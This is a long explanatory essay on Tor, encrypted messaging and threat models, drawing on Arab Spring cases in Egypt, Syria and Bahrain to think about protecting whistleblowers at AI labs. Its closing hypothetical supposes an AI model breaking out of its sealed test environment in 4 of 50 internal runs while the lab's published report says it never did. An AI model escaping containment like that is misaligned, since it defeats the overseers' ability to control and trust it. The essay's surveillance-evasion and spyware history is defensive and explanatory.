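# Tor and other dissident anonymity tools as a model for protecting AI-lab whistleblowers

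## What do Tor and encrypted messaging hide, and from whom?

Tor is free software and a network of several thousand volunteer-run servers that together let people use the internet without revealing which sites they visit to anyone watching their connection. Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal scramble messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Activists in Egypt, Syria and other countries of the Arab Spring used both to hide from states that monitored the network. The same tools seem an obvious choice for an employee reporting a safety problem at an AI company, who also has reason to fear being identified by a powerful organisation, but whether they help depends on what they hide and from whom. Tor's developers have written extensively about this, including what Tor doesn't hide.

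A *threat model* is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can see and do. Whether Tor is safe depends on the threat model. Tor can prevent an internet provider from seeing which website someone visits, but the website's operator still learns the visitor's name if the visitor types it in.

Tor mainly hides *metadata*, which is data about a communication (who, when, how much) rather than its content. Goldschlag, Reed and Syverson (1999), in *Onion Routing for Anonymous and Private Internet Connections*, compared ordinary encryption to a paper envelope. It hides the letter, but anyone who handles the envelope can still see who is writing to whom, and how often. They designed onion routing, the technique behind Tor, to hide that information too.

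*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board guide for engineers, defines anonymity relative to an *anonymity set*, the group of people among whom an observer cannot identify the real source. The size of the set depends on what the observer already knows. For a website that receives an unsigned message over Tor, the set may include hundreds of thousands of possible senders, but it shrinks to six for anyone who also knows that only six people had read the attached document.

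*Anonymity* means that the recipient of a message does not know who sent it. *Pseudonymity* means that the recipient knows the sender by an assumed name and can link messages sent under it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a pseudonym protects its owner less the more often they use it and the more personal data others can link to it. *Confidentiality* means that the recipient knows who the sender is and keeps it from everyone else. This protects the sender from eavesdroppers and intermediaries, but not from a recipient who reveals the sender's identity.

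### How Tor builds a circuit

Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, in *Tor*, the 2004 paper that set out the design, describe a network of servers called relays. The user's software, the client, downloads a signed list of relays and picks a path through at least three of them. This path is a *circuit*, and the client builds it one relay at a time:

1. The client contacts the first relay and the two agree on a secret key by a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number (x and y), one sends gˣ and the other gʸ, and both can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the two messages. The client encrypts its half with the relay's public key, so it can be sure which relay it has reached. The client itself presents no key and no name.
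2. Through this encrypted link the client asks the first relay to extend the circuit to a second one, and encloses a fresh half of the exchange that only the second relay can open. The client and the second relay now share a key of their own, although the second relay has only ever dealt with the first.
3. The client repeats the step to reach the third relay, the *exit*, which will make the connection to the outside world.
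4. To send data, the client cuts it into cells of a fixed size (512 bytes in the 2004 design) and encrypts each cell with the third relay's key, then the second's, then the first's. In symbols, it sends E₁(E₂(E₃(message))). Each relay strips one layer and passes the rest along. Replies come back the other way: each relay adds a layer and the client removes all three.

The "onion" in the name refers to these layers. Because the client builds the circuit in stages, it shares a separate, short-lived key with each relay. Once the circuit closes and the relays delete those keys, someone who recorded the traffic and later seizes a relay cannot decrypt the recording.

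What each party can see follows from who talks to whom:

| Party | The user's network address | The destination | The content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider or Wi-Fi operator | Yes | No, only the first relay | No |
| First relay | Yes | No, only the second relay | No |
| Middle relay | No | No | No |
| Exit relay | No | Yes | Only if the user's connection to the site is itself unencrypted |
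| Destination | No, only the exit relay's address | – | Yes, including any name the user gives |

No single party in the table has both the user's address and the destination, unless the user reveals their identity to the destination. A Tor Project blogger, phobos (2011), in *Protecting your Internet traffic in volatile times*, described this to Egyptian users as separating who you are from where you are going on the internet.

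Tor protects anonymity only if its relays do not pool what they see, and nobody can guarantee that. *Trust-based Anonymous Communication* (Johnson, Syverson and colleagues, 2011) notes that volunteers run the relays and nobody verifies their identities or intentions. One operator can add as many relays as he can find internet addresses for. This openness also let the network grow from 32 relays in May 2004 to about 2,500 in April 2011, when several hundred thousand people used it every day.

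Those users are part of the protection. Dingledine and colleagues therefore treat ease of use as a security requirement, since a system that is hard to use has fewer users and so a smaller anonymity set. Johnson and colleagues point out that a company or government body that could afford to run a private Tor for its own staff would get little protection from it, because anyone could tell that all traffic leaving it came from that organisation unless outsiders also used the network.

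### Bridges and onion services

Tor publishes its list of relays, so a provider can check whether its customers connect to any of them. A match shows that a customer is using Tor, but not what for. A censor can also block every address on the list. Mathewson and Murdoch report in *Top changes in Tor since the 2004 design paper (Part 2)* that some censors did this, and that others blocked the few servers from which clients fetched the list.

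Tor's developers responded with *bridges*, unlisted entry points to the network for people whose provider blocks or watches the public ones. They hand out the addresses a few at a time, by email, on the web and through personal contacts, to make it hard for a censor to collect them all. Some censors then began inspecting traffic for patterns typical of Tor. The developers first made Tor's opening handshake look more like a web browser's. This didn't help when Iran blocked encrypted web browsing for a time, so they added *pluggable transports*, separate programs that reshape Tor traffic into another form that is hard to recognise. These measures make detection less likely but don't rule it out. phobos told users that with a bridge their provider was "unlikely" to notice Tor.

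An *onion service* is a server that people can reach only through Tor, which hides the locations of both server and visitor. The server picks a few relays as introduction points, keeps a circuit open to each, and publishes a signed list of them under an address that ends in .onion. A visitor's client picks another relay as a meeting place, builds a circuit to it and leaves a random token there. It then sends the server an encrypted message through an introduction point, giving the meeting place and the token. If the server wants to answer, it builds its own circuit to the meeting place and presents the token, and the relay there joins the two circuits. Whoever runs that relay can't identify the visitor or the server, or read what passes between them. The connection also has no exit relay, so no part of it runs outside Tor, where somebody could listen.

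### What end-to-end encryption adds

On an ordinary web visit, the exit relay removes the last layer of Tor's encryption and forwards what is underneath. If that is an unencrypted page, the exit's operator can read it, and Dingledine and colleagues warn that a hostile operator can impersonate the site. End-to-end encryption prevents the operator from reading messages. The sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so relays, internet providers and the messaging company carry text they cannot read. *Counter Galois Onion* (nickm, 2025), a post by a Tor developer, mentions that apps such as Signal also destroy the key to a message as soon as they have decrypted it, so that nobody can steal the key later and read old messages.

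Encrypted messaging still exposes metadata. The messaging company has to deliver each message, so it can usually learn which accounts are in touch and when. The user's internet provider can see a connection to the messaging service. Cooper and colleagues use the term traffic analysis for inferring information from the presence, timing, direction and size of traffic, even when all of it is encrypted.

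The *endpoints*, the devices at either end, stay exposed too. A message is readable on the device before encryption and after decryption, so somebody who controls the phone or laptop can read it there. Neither encryption nor Tor prevents this. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023), written by a Tor developer, excludes endpoint compromise from its scope. SecureDrop is a system that newsrooms use to receive documents from sources, and its *Threat Model* likewise assumes that the source has authentic copies of the Tor Browser and of Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor.

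People who publish from inside a watched country combine these tools. For example, a woman with a video of a police shooting might connect to Tor through a bridge and upload the file over an encrypted web connection to a site abroad. She might instead send it through an encrypted messenger running over Tor to a contact outside the country, who publishes it. Her local internet provider sees an encrypted connection to the bridge, whose address is on no public list. The exit relay sees the destination but not the video. The site or the contact gets the video and the exit relay's address instead of hers. The file itself can still contain identifying details, such as a voice, the view from a particular window, or the location that a phone writes into its recordings.

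### The adversary in the 2004 design, and what Tor leaves exposed to it

In theoretical analyses of anonymity systems, researchers usually assume a global passive adversary, who can watch the entire network at once. Dingledine and colleagues did not claim that Tor protects against anyone that strong. They assumed an adversary who can observe some fraction of the traffic, create, alter, delete or delay traffic, run his own relays, and break into some fraction of the others.

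Tor offers weaker protection than older anonymous email systems because it is built for speed. Those systems hold messages back and shuffle them before sending them on, which defeats much stronger watchers but makes web browsing or live chat impossible. Tor forwards cells immediately, so the traffic keeps its timing pattern.

That leaves Tor open to *traffic confirmation*, matching the timing and volume of traffic at both ends of a connection to show that two parties are talking. If a burst of data leaves a flat in Cairo and a burst of the same size reaches a website a second later, and this keeps happening, someone watching both ends can link the two without decrypting anything. An active attacker can impose a timing pattern on the traffic at one end and look for it at the other. Johnson and colleagues report that experiments confirmed the attack takes trivial resources. They judged the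 known defences (dummy traffic, delays) ineffective, impractical, or both. The 2004 design therefore left confirmation out of its goals. It was meant to stop *traffic analysis* in a narrower sense than the one above, where the attacker uses traffic patterns to work out where in the network to watch.

Tor's design can make it unlikely that an attacker observes both ends of a connection. If an attacker controls a fraction c/n of the network's capacity and the client picks relays at random, he controls both the first and last relays of a given circuit with probability (c/n)². With a tenth of the network, that is about one circuit in a hundred. But this calculation covers only attackers who depend on the client happening to pick their relays. An organisation that runs the user's Wi-Fi can already observe one end, and if it can also watch the destination, it can observe both.

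According to Perry, the FBI carried out the only publicly documented fine-grained traffic analysis against a Tor user. It already suspected a particular person because it had an informant in the group. Agents monitored the suspect's Wi-Fi, sent a series of small "ping" messages to the chat account under investigation, and found that their timing overlapped with that of the Wi-Fi traffic.

The prior suspicion mattered, for a statistical reason. Perry gives the example of software that recognises visits to certain websites from the pattern of encrypted traffic. It catches 90% of the real visits and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others, which sounds excellent. If one visit in 10,000 is a real one, though, the share of its alarms that are correct is

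(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 8.3%.

If one visit in 100 is real, the same formula gives about 90%. Evidence that would be nearly useless against all Tor users can be very useful to an adversary who starts with a short list of suspects.

In the 2004 paper, Dingledine and colleagues also say that Tor does not try to conceal who is connected to the network. On a small network, knowing who is connected can be enough to identify someone. According to Perry, when somebody sent a bomb threat to Harvard over Tor, investigators used the campus connection logs to narrow the suspects to a single Tor user, without tracing the message through the relays.

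Tor also does not remove identifying information that applications send. Browsers, for example, send details that can distinguish one visitor from another. The 2004 design relied on separate filtering software to remove these details, and the Tor Browser does this today.

It is harder to say how much these weaknesses matter in practice. Perry cites a study of 136 court cases, which found that investigators identified people mainly through users' own mistakes and that attacks on the Tor protocol were exceptionally rare. Court files include only the methods disclosed in court, so they may understate what intelligence services can do. They are probably a fair guide to what an adversary with ordinary means can do.

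### What has changed since 2004

Tor clients used to pick a new first relay for every circuit. If an attacker holds a tenth of the network, a user who builds 100 circuits this way has a 63% chance that at least one is compromised (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one can be enough to identify the user. Clients now choose a few first relays, called *guards*, and keep them for months. Mathewson and Murdoch explain that users with honest guards are safe from this attack for as long as they keep them, while users with a hostile guard have more of their circuits compromised (about a tenth in this example, instead of a hundredth).

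The original Tor network sent no dummy traffic. Clients now exchange some with their guard, mainly to blur the records internet routers keep of who connected to whom, when, and how many bytes passed. Perry estimates that this padding forces anyone using such records to work with 30-minute windows instead of 15-second ones. Companies also buy and sell these records, which weakens the 2004 design's assumption that no adversary can watch the whole network. Anyone who buys enough of them gets a low-resolution version of that view. Perry adds that, on their own, the records have mostly led investigators to bother several innocent Tor users.

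Dingledine and colleagues wrongly claimed in their 2004 paper that Tor's integrity checks prevent "tagging", in which a hostile relay alters a cell on its way into the network and an accomplice looks for the damage on its way out. As nickm explains, the checks happen only at the end of the circuit, and the cipher allows controlled changes. Each relay's layer encrypts the text P with a secret stream S to give C = S ⊕ P, where ⊕ flips a bit of P wherever S has a 1. If the first relay adds a pattern M in the same way, the cell decrypts to P ⊕ M, and an accomplice at the exit can add M again to recover P. An honest exit gets garbage, so the circuit fails and the client tries again until it happens to pick the accomplice. If the attacker controls c of the n relays, his share of the traffic rises from (c/n)² to c/n, and he can match the two ends of each circuit with certainty before the user has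 sent anything.

Perry describes a real attack of the same kind, in which a group at Carnegie Mellon University altered cell headers and helped the FBI identify Tor users on a large scale. Tor's developers fixed that vulnerability. They have also written a new cipher, Counter Galois Onion, under which any tampering makes the whole message and all later ones unrecoverable. In November 2025, nickm reported that the code existed for both versions of the Tor software but was not yet on by default in the newer one, and that onion services still lacked it.

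Perry's document, which Tor's developers still list as an open proposal, drops the distinction between traffic analysis and traffic confirmation. It ranks attacks by how often they err, what position the attacker needs and how much he gains. One attack requires only control of the user's local network and some relays. The attacker blocks the user's connections to all guards except his own, and the client keeps trying guards from a list of up to 60 without warning the user. An attacker who runs 1% of guard capacity has a more than 45% chance of having at least one guard on that list. Combined with tagging, this attack could strip a user of all anonymity, and Perry concedes that in those circumstances Tor was less secure than a simple one-server proxy. The guard problem does not yet have a fix.

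The Tor Project's *Threat Model* pages, written for general readers, sort adversaries by position into four groups: client-side attackers, who flood the network from an ordinary Tor client; local attackers, such as an internet provider or a compromised Wi-Fi network; network attackers, who run relays; and project attackers, who target the software, infrastructure or staff. The last group was hardly present in 2004, when the worry was mostly about tampered software. It now includes people who join mailing lists to sow division, or who try to bribe or intimidate the staff who hunt for malicious relays. The pages are unfinished and still lack the section on onion services.

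### Hiding the path and hiding the person

Dingledine and colleagues write in the 2004 paper that because Tor does not alter the content of a connection, it can carry services that are "anonymous to the network yet authenticated to the responder". Their example is SSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer, where the user has to prove who she is. Her login identifies her to the remote computer, but her internet provider cannot tell which computer she logged in to.

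The original aim, as Syverson and his colleagues described it in a 1996 paper, was "to separate identification from routing", not to provide anonymous communication. Syverson quotes the paper in a later talk, *A Peel of Onion*, and gives the example of a US Navy petty officer in a hotel in a country called Repressia who wants to read and post on a Navy website. The website may know who she is. The danger is that the hotel's network, or the state behind it, will see a guest connect to the US Navy.

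Hiding the network path and hiding the person are separate problems. An employee who logs in to a regulator's website over Tor from her own laptop and signs her report has hidden the path, but the regulator knows her name and she relies on it to keep that confidential. If a colleague sends the regulator an unsigned note over the office Wi-Fi without Tor, the regulator receives no name, but the office network has a record of the connection.

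Some of Tor's earliest users wanted to hide only the path of their traffic. Dingledine and colleagues reported in 2004 that administrators at several companies had begun sending whole departments' web traffic through Tor so that other divisions of the same company could not read it.

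## How well did these tools protect activists in the Arab Spring?

The Arab Spring was a wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread to Egypt, Bahrain, Libya and Syria within a few months. Protesters organised and published online over networks their governments controlled, which made the uprisings a hard test of Tor and encrypted messaging. In the cases that researchers and journalists have documented, Tor's encryption held. Governments mostly got around it by infecting laptops, tricking activists into revealing their internet addresses, torturing detainees for passwords and using informers. Egypt's government also shut off the internet, which Tor needs to work.

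### Egypt

Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. *Egyptians turn to Tor to organise dissent online* (Cochrane, 2011) reported from Tor's own logs that about 500 people in Egypt used Tor that day and nearly 2,500 did two days later. Those 2,500 were about 1.7% of Tor's users worldwide, but only about one in 9,000 of Egypt's 23 million or so internet users. Jacob Appelbaum, a member of the Tor team, told Cochrane that Tor probably played "only a small part for only a few thousand people".

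Tor worked as designed for those few thousand users. TE Data, a large Egyptian provider, blocked websites by their IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections and servers. Tor Project's *Recent events in Egypt* calls this filtering heavy-handed but sloppy. The filtering could not stop Tor users from reaching Twitter, because TE Data saw only the address of a Tor relay.

On the evening of 27 January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered a complete internet shutdown. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed it from public routing records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2013). The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers around the world use it to decide where to send each packet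 of data. If a provider withdraws its announcements, routers elsewhere delete its addresses from their tables and have nowhere to send packets meant for its customers, even though the cables are intact.

At 20:00 GMT, routers abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses. Over the next two hours 236 of these blocks disappeared, and roughly 2,500 more followed in about 20 minutes starting at 22:12. By 23:30 only 176 were left. The shutdown was easier for the government because few companies carried Egypt's international traffic and most of the undersea cables led to a single facility, the Ramses Exchange.

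Some packets could still leave the country. Dainotti and colleagues noticed this because some Egyptian networks kept sending traffic from computers infected with Conficker, a worm that probes random addresses without needing instructions. Other infected machines, which needed instructions from a controller abroad, stopped sending until the routes were restored. Tor also needs replies, because a client cannot agree on a key with its first relay, even if that relay is a bridge, unless the relay's answer reaches it. The answer had no route into Egypt. Dingledine and Appelbaum wrote later that year in *How governments have tried to block Tor*, "When Egypt unplugged its Internet, no more Tor either."

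Tor's executive director, Lewman (2011), reported that volunteers abroad responded by adding relays and bridges to the network. Most Egyptians, however, could not reach any of them. The exception, a provider whose customers included the stock exchange and several banks, stayed connected until 31 January. The Tor Project, which identifies it as Noor, found that Tor worked perfectly there, and Channel Daily News reported that the number of Tor clients connecting from Noor quadrupled in 24 hours. The other routes returned on the morning of 2 February. The shutdown had not stopped the protests, and Dainotti and colleagues think it may even have brought more people onto the streets.

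Egyptians could get round the internet shutdown by telephone. Telecomix, a volunteer group that helps people evade censorship, asked European providers to reopen old dial-up modem lines, and The World (2013) reports that they did so free of charge. The group shared the numbers on social media and sent them to random fax machines in Egypt. Nobody knows how many people dialled in, as a member told Deutsche Welle that Telecomix had not switched on its login statistics. The connections were not private, since the calls ran over state-controlled telephone lines, and the Tor Project warned users that the authorities could analyse the calls.

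Wael Ghonim, the best-known anonymous activist in Egypt, was a Google marketing executive who secretly ran a Facebook page that helped to start the protests. When the police found out who he was, they arrested and interrogated him, as WRTI (2012) reports, and he spent 12 days blindfolded in a cell, according to Human Rights Watch's *Why Ghonim's Passion Reignited Revolt* (2011). Newsweek's *How Wael Ghonim Sparked Egypt's Uprising* reports that he had arranged for an online associate called Wahab to keep the page running if he vanished and to reveal his name on 8 February. The plan required at least one person to know his name, because otherwise nobody could have raised the alarm when he went missing.

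### Syria: a state that owned the lines

Syria's government mostly kept the internet running and watched it. A state company, the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, owned all the fixed lines, according to a report archived by UNHCR, and the government controlled the connection to the outside world. In October 2007, the company had invited bids for a system to monitor all data on the Syrian internet, including web browsing, email and instant messages, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Syria*.

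In October 2011 Telecomix published 600 gigabytes of leaked logs from seven filtering machines, made by the American company Blue Coat, that handled Syrian web traffic. *Censorship in the Wild* (Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2014) analysed 751 million requests from these logs, covering nine days in July and August 2011. The machines blocked fewer than 1% of requests. They targeted instant messaging, Israeli sites, particular opposition pages on Facebook, and any web address that contained one of five forbidden words. One was "proxy", which also appears in the code behind Facebook's "Like" buttons, so the filter blocked hundreds of thousands of those by accident.

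Syria's filters let most Tor traffic through. Chaabane and colleagues found that they blocked only 1.38% of about 95,000 requests to 1,111 Tor relays. One of the seven filtering machines did nearly all of this blocking. It blocked relays for hours at a time and then allowed them again, which may mean that somebody was testing a new method. Chaabane and colleagues date the first reported block of the Tor network to December 2012, when Tor Project's *Automatic Censorship Report for 2012-12-20* (2012) flagged a possible censorship event in Syria, where Tor had 9,151 users. There were narrower blocks before then. Dingledine and Appelbaum describe one provider that briefly cut Tor connections in June 2011, and Leitl's *Syria blackout?* (2012) relayed a report from KheOps, a Telecomix volunteer, that Tor seemed to be unavailable on mobile connections.

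The filters let Tor through, but whoever ran them could still have listed the connections that used it. The logs had a field for the address of each user's connection. Telecomix blanked or scrambled these addresses before publishing the logs, but the operators had the originals. They could not have seen what people were using Tor for. Dingledine and Appelbaum displayed two log entries for comparison. One contains the full web address the user requested, while the other records only which computer connected to which, when, and how much data passed.

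In May 2011 someone began intercepting Syrians' encrypted connections to Facebook. When a browser opens such a connection, the site proves its identity with a digital certificate signed by a trusted authority. The interceptor substituted a certificate that no recognised authority had signed, so browsers displayed a warning. Anyone who clicked past it gave the interceptor access to their account. The digital-rights group EFF called the attack amateurish but pointed out that the warning was the only defence, and that people learn to dismiss such warnings because harmless faults so often trigger them.

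EFF advised Syrians to reach Facebook through Tor, whose encryption would protect the connection from interception inside Syria. EFF could not confirm who was intercepting the connections. *Syrian Facebook*, an article from the Committee to Protect Journalists, argues that the interception affected home connections and so required equipment deep inside the country's telecoms network, which points towards the state.

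The same article describes a much simpler attack. That month, Syrian security officials were visiting activists, demanding their Facebook passwords and telling them not to change them. KheOps writes in *#OpSyria* that the authorities tortured some activists for their Facebook and Gmail logins, then used the accounts to track down their friends and relatives. Encrypting the connection to an account doesn't keep out someone who has the password, and that person can read years of messages and see the owner's contacts.

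### Infected devices

*When Governments Hack Opponents* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed study of how governments attacked activists' computers. People who thought a government might be targeting them gave the researchers suspicious files and links. Some groups also let the researchers search their correspondence, which for Bahrain and Syria came to tens of thousands of emails and instant messages. The researchers ran the files on isolated machines, traced the servers the files contacted, and compared the results with court papers and victims' accounts.

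| Country | Targets covered | What Marczak and colleagues collected | Consequences they judged probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | At least 12 activists, trade unionists, journalists and others | 8 samples of the spyware FinSpy; 7 address-revealing links sent privately and over 200 posted in public | An activist's one-year prison term; a police raid on a house |
| Syria | 10–20 people with technical backgrounds, whose contacts passed them suspect files | 40–50 samples, mostly of cheap or free spying software | Interrogators used stolen material; embarrassing material discredited opposition members |
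| United Arab Emirates | 7 activists and journalists | 31 samples of 7 types | Theft of a password and emails |

The Syrian attacks often began soon after government forces detained someone, when that person's account would start sending files to friends. One file was disguised as a PDF of a plan for an uprising in Aleppo. The attackers had put a hidden character in its name that makes Windows display the letters after it backwards, so a program ending in "fdp.scr" appeared to end in "rcs.pdf". Opening it installed DarkComet, a free program that records keystrokes, the screen, the webcam and the microphone, and copies files. DarkComet sent what it gathered to an address belonging to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment.

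Other files exploited the fear of surveillance. The attackers offered a fake version of Freegate, a censorship-evasion tool, and fake "Facebook Security" and "anti-hacker" programs. The most elaborate fake claimed to encrypt Skype calls. The people most likely to want it were those who were more careful about security than their friends. It had its own website, a demonstration video on YouTube, and "Encrypt" and "DeCrypt" buttons that only produced fake messages while DarkComet installed itself.

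The attackers did not need to break any encryption for this, because they read messages on the infected computers. One detainee recalled a policeman mentioning an old conversation with a friend and adding, "At that time we were taking information from your laptop." Marczak and colleagues call their evidence for government involvement strong but circumstantial. It consists of such accounts, the pattern of arrests followed by infected messages, and the server's address. The government never shut the server down, even though the international press had published that address.

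The attackers could also exploit a single infection for a long time. Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates, opened a document that installed spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. He noticed strange logins to his Gmail account and changed his password, but the logins continued because the attackers had created a second password, of a type that Google provides for other applications, and it still worked.

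### Bahrain: one click

In Bahrain, the attackers mostly wanted to identify critics of the government, many of whom posted on Twitter under pseudonyms. Twitter and Facebook had the IP addresses these critics posted from, but Bahrain could not easily compel foreign companies to hand them over. The attackers therefore got the addresses from the critics themselves.

In Bahrain, attackers sent critics links, usually from accounts the critics had reason to trust. The links ran through a free web service that records the IP address of everyone who clicks. The government could then require the local internet provider to disclose the subscriber's name and street address, as the activist organisation Bahrain Watch (2013) explains. The attackers also sent emails with an embedded image that revealed the recipient's IP address as soon as their software loaded it. Some of the attackers' Twitter accounts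 imitated real ones by replacing a small "l" with a capital "I", which looks the same in Twitter's typeface.

Ali Al-Shofa was 17 when police raided his home at dawn on 12 March 2013. He was charged with calling the king a "dictator" and "fallen one" on the Twitter account of a village news page. On 8 December 2012, an account called Red Sky, whose owner police had reportedly arrested in October, had sent the page's Facebook account a link to what looked like a protest video. Someone in Bahrain clicked the link once. About 22 hours after the link was created, prosecutors connected an IP address to the news page, and the provider's records led them to Ali's father. A court sentenced Ali to a year in prison.

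An IP address identifies a connection, which several people may share. Another recipient, whom Marczak and colleagues call M, clicked a link from Red Sky while using the internet connection of a house in M's village. Police later raided the house, looking for the person who paid for the line. The attackers also targeted the Twitter account of a trade union at the local branch of Yokogawa, a Japanese company. The police questioned the union's leader about its tweets, and the company dismissed him. It later emerged that he had run the account. Marczak and colleagues list his dismissal as a possible, rather than probable, result of the links.

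Bahrain Watch's *The IP Spy Files* (2013) counted more than 120 targeted accounts and 11 people jailed since October 2012 over anonymous tweets about the king. The government told Silicon UK that it was committed to safeguarding people's privacy (*From Bahrain To Belarus*).

This is the attack described here that Tor would most clearly have stopped. If Ali's connection had run through Tor, the link would have recorded the address of an exit relay. A pseudonymous author who uses Tor for every post but opens one link in an ordinary browser is exposed in the same way as Ali. Reporters Without Borders notes, in a report carried by Refworld, that activists often tweeted straight from their phones without Tor or a similar tool.

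Tor would not have helped against the other Bahraini campaign, which used FinSpy, spyware that Gamma International sells only to governments. FinSpy can record Skype conversations and collect passwords from more than 20 programs. To find out whether anyone used what it stole, Marczak and colleagues asked Bahrain Watch to set up a fake login page, then saved its password on a test computer and infected the computer. One minute after the spyware sent the password to a server in Bahrain, somebody visited Bahrain Watch's site. When they repeated the test, they got a visit from the same address. Gamma denied selling the software to Bahrain, but files leaked in 2014 contradicted this. Common Dreams (2014) reports that the files included chat messages about reinfecting targets, and that Bahrain Watch identified an opposition leader, Hasan Mushaima, as one of the targets.

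### Informers, and the limits of the record

Digital tools could not stop neighbours from informing on activists. The Irish Times' *Inside Assad's surveillance state* (2025), based on Syrian intelligence files leaked after the regime fell in December 2024, describes how the agencies commissioned "studies" of ordinary people's opinions, relatives and friends. It quotes a neighbourhood official in Damascus whose opinion was often the starting point for a study and could decide whether someone went to prison. Having family abroad was enough to arouse suspicion. Another man recalled that beggars, street sellers and taxi drivers were known to work for the intelligence services.

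Ordinary phone calls were no safer. In March 2011 a team of military intelligence officers listened over loudspeakers to the calls of a Reuters journalist, Suleiman al-Khalidi, according to one of the officers cited in Reporters Without Borders' *Assad's war on journalists*. Agents arrested al-Khalidi when he told his contact "I am at the door". An encrypted call would have hidden those words, but an informer in the street could still have spotted him.

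The record probably overstates the share of attacks made through activists' devices. Marczak and colleagues asked people for suspicious files, so they found attacks that use files, and they say their collection is not representative. A state that matches traffic at both ends of a Tor connection leaves no trace on the victim's laptop. Many of the people Syria identified are also dead, missing or in prison and cannot say what their interrogators knew.

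Even so, attacks on Tor probably played little part. The Irish Times and Reporters Without Borders found informers' reports, phone taps and captured messages in the agencies' own files, and describe no attack on Tor, which is consistent with the victims' accounts. Cheap spyware also makes this plausible, since DarkComet was free and a commercial alternative, Blackshades, sold for €40. A government that can arrest one activist and send files from his account has little need for traffic analysis. This also fits the court cases that Perry cites.

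### How the material got out

Syria expelled foreign journalists soon after the uprising began, and a Reporters Without Borders report on Refworld describes how residents took over their work. Some people filmed with their phones and sent the video straight to streaming sites. Others copied files to USB sticks and passed them from hand to hand until somebody could upload them. People near the borders used Lebanese or Turkish networks, which the Syrian state did not control. Local committees built a network of contributors across the country, posted their videos on YouTube and sent them to foreign media. Syrians abroad alerted journalists and politicians where they lived.

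Several groups circulated footage at once, which made it hard to suppress. In February 2012 the government blocked Bambuser, a Swedish site for live phone video, but international television stations had already broadcast its footage of the bombardment of Homs. The authorities also tried to stop video at its origin by slowing the internet almost every Friday, when the largest protests took place, and often cutting power and phone service in protest areas. Media organisations and charities sent in satellite phones, whose signals can reveal the user's location.

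On the night of 4 September 2011, Telecomix diverted Syrian web traffic to a page that explained how to install Tor and use encrypted connections. Volunteers then helped people who contacted them over an encrypted chat channel send videos, photographs and witness accounts out of Syria. When the country went offline for two days in November 2012, the group again offered dial-up numbers, but EFF warned that these lines were not secure.

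The people who passed information to journalists were often the most exposed. Reporters Without Borders knew of dozens of Syrians whom the authorities had arrested and tortured for giving interviews to foreign media, and of others arrested for working with journalists. A witness's safety also depends on how the reporter communicates. Al-Khalidi's calls, for example, went out over a loudspeaker.

### How outsiders checked it

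In the interview *Tor, Anonymität und der arabische Frühling*, Appelbaum argued that an anonymous person can be a credible source. That depends on what the person supplies. A recorded voice describing a quiet street, for example, gives listeners nothing to check. During the 2012 shutdown, Syrians could phone Speak2Tweet, which posted recordings of their voices on Twitter, but EFF (2012) noted that there was no way to confirm that the messages came from inside Syria.

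Protest footage gives an editor much more to check, even when the uploader is unknown. The editor can compare a minaret, a shop sign and a line of hills in the video with satellite images and older photographs to work out where the camera stood. Shadows and weather help establish the time. If three people who do not know each other filmed the same march from different corners, the editor can check each video against the others, and a forger would have had to fake all three consistently. Thousands of people saw a large protest or the shelling of a district, and many could describe it independently.

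Location matching can endanger the person who filmed, because the details that help an editor in London identify the street can also help a security officer in Homs find the window it was filmed from. It also establishes only what the camera recorded, so a genuine, correctly located video of a collapsing building may not show who fired the shell.

Technical evidence from the uprisings could be even easier to check. A Syrian whom EFF names only as Mohammad sent the organisation the fake Facebook certificate, and EFF published a copy. Anyone could then check, without trusting Mohammad, that no recognised authority had signed it. More than 600 networks worldwide recorded Egypt's internet routes disappearing and returning during the shutdown, and RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* archives those records.

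The Blue Coat logs were harder to authenticate, since they came from a secret system through the activist group Telecomix. Chaabane and colleagues accepted them as authentic because Blue Coat had confirmed that at least 13 of its machines were in use in Syria, some of the patterns in the logs matched events that others had reported independently, and Telecomix had worked on censorship before. If Blue Coat had denied that its machines were there, the case for the logs would have been weaker, and the leaker's identity would have mattered more.

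### When the tools worked

Tor protected people best when many others could have done the same thing. A state that watches its own network can see who connects to Tor, so it only has to search among the country's own Tor users. Dingledine and Appelbaum argued that because 40,000 people in Iran used Tor, almost all of them must be ordinary citizens. Egypt had only 2,500 users, but that was still far too many for a connection to Tor to identify anyone as the author of a particular post. Only a handful of people could plausibly have written for the Yokogawa union's account, and the union's leader would have been the obvious suspect even without an IP address.

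The tools also protected activists only if the adversary could watch the network but not reach the person's laptop, friends or home. This was true for an unidentified Egyptian who posted through Tor in the days before the shutdown, but not for a Syrian activist whose friend was already in custody, because the police could write to her from the friend's account.

Finally, people had to be able to verify the evidence without its author. Someone who filmed a march of thousands could upload the video, delete it from the phone and never answer a question about it, because anyone could check the video against the street, other witnesses and other footage.

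## How does an AI-lab employee's position differ from a dissident's?

An employee who reports a safety problem at an AI company is usually easier to identify than an activist who posts a video of a protest. Few colleagues could have made the same report, the company controls the work laptop and network, and outsiders often can't check the evidence without the employee's help. But the employee has less to fear, because a company can dismiss and sue people but can't jail or torture them, and the employee can sometimes take the company to court.

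Suppose an evaluator at an AI lab with 3,000 staff tests models for dangerous abilities before release. The lab has just published a safety report stating that its latest model never broke out of its sealed test environment. In a shared folder, she finds a file with the results of an internal test, finished two weeks before publication, in which the model broke out in 4 of 50 runs. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the test using an early version of the model or the environment having a fault that engineers have since fixed. She doesn't know, and she worries that asking would mark her as a critic. Forty people can open the folder, and eight of them, including her, have opened the file.

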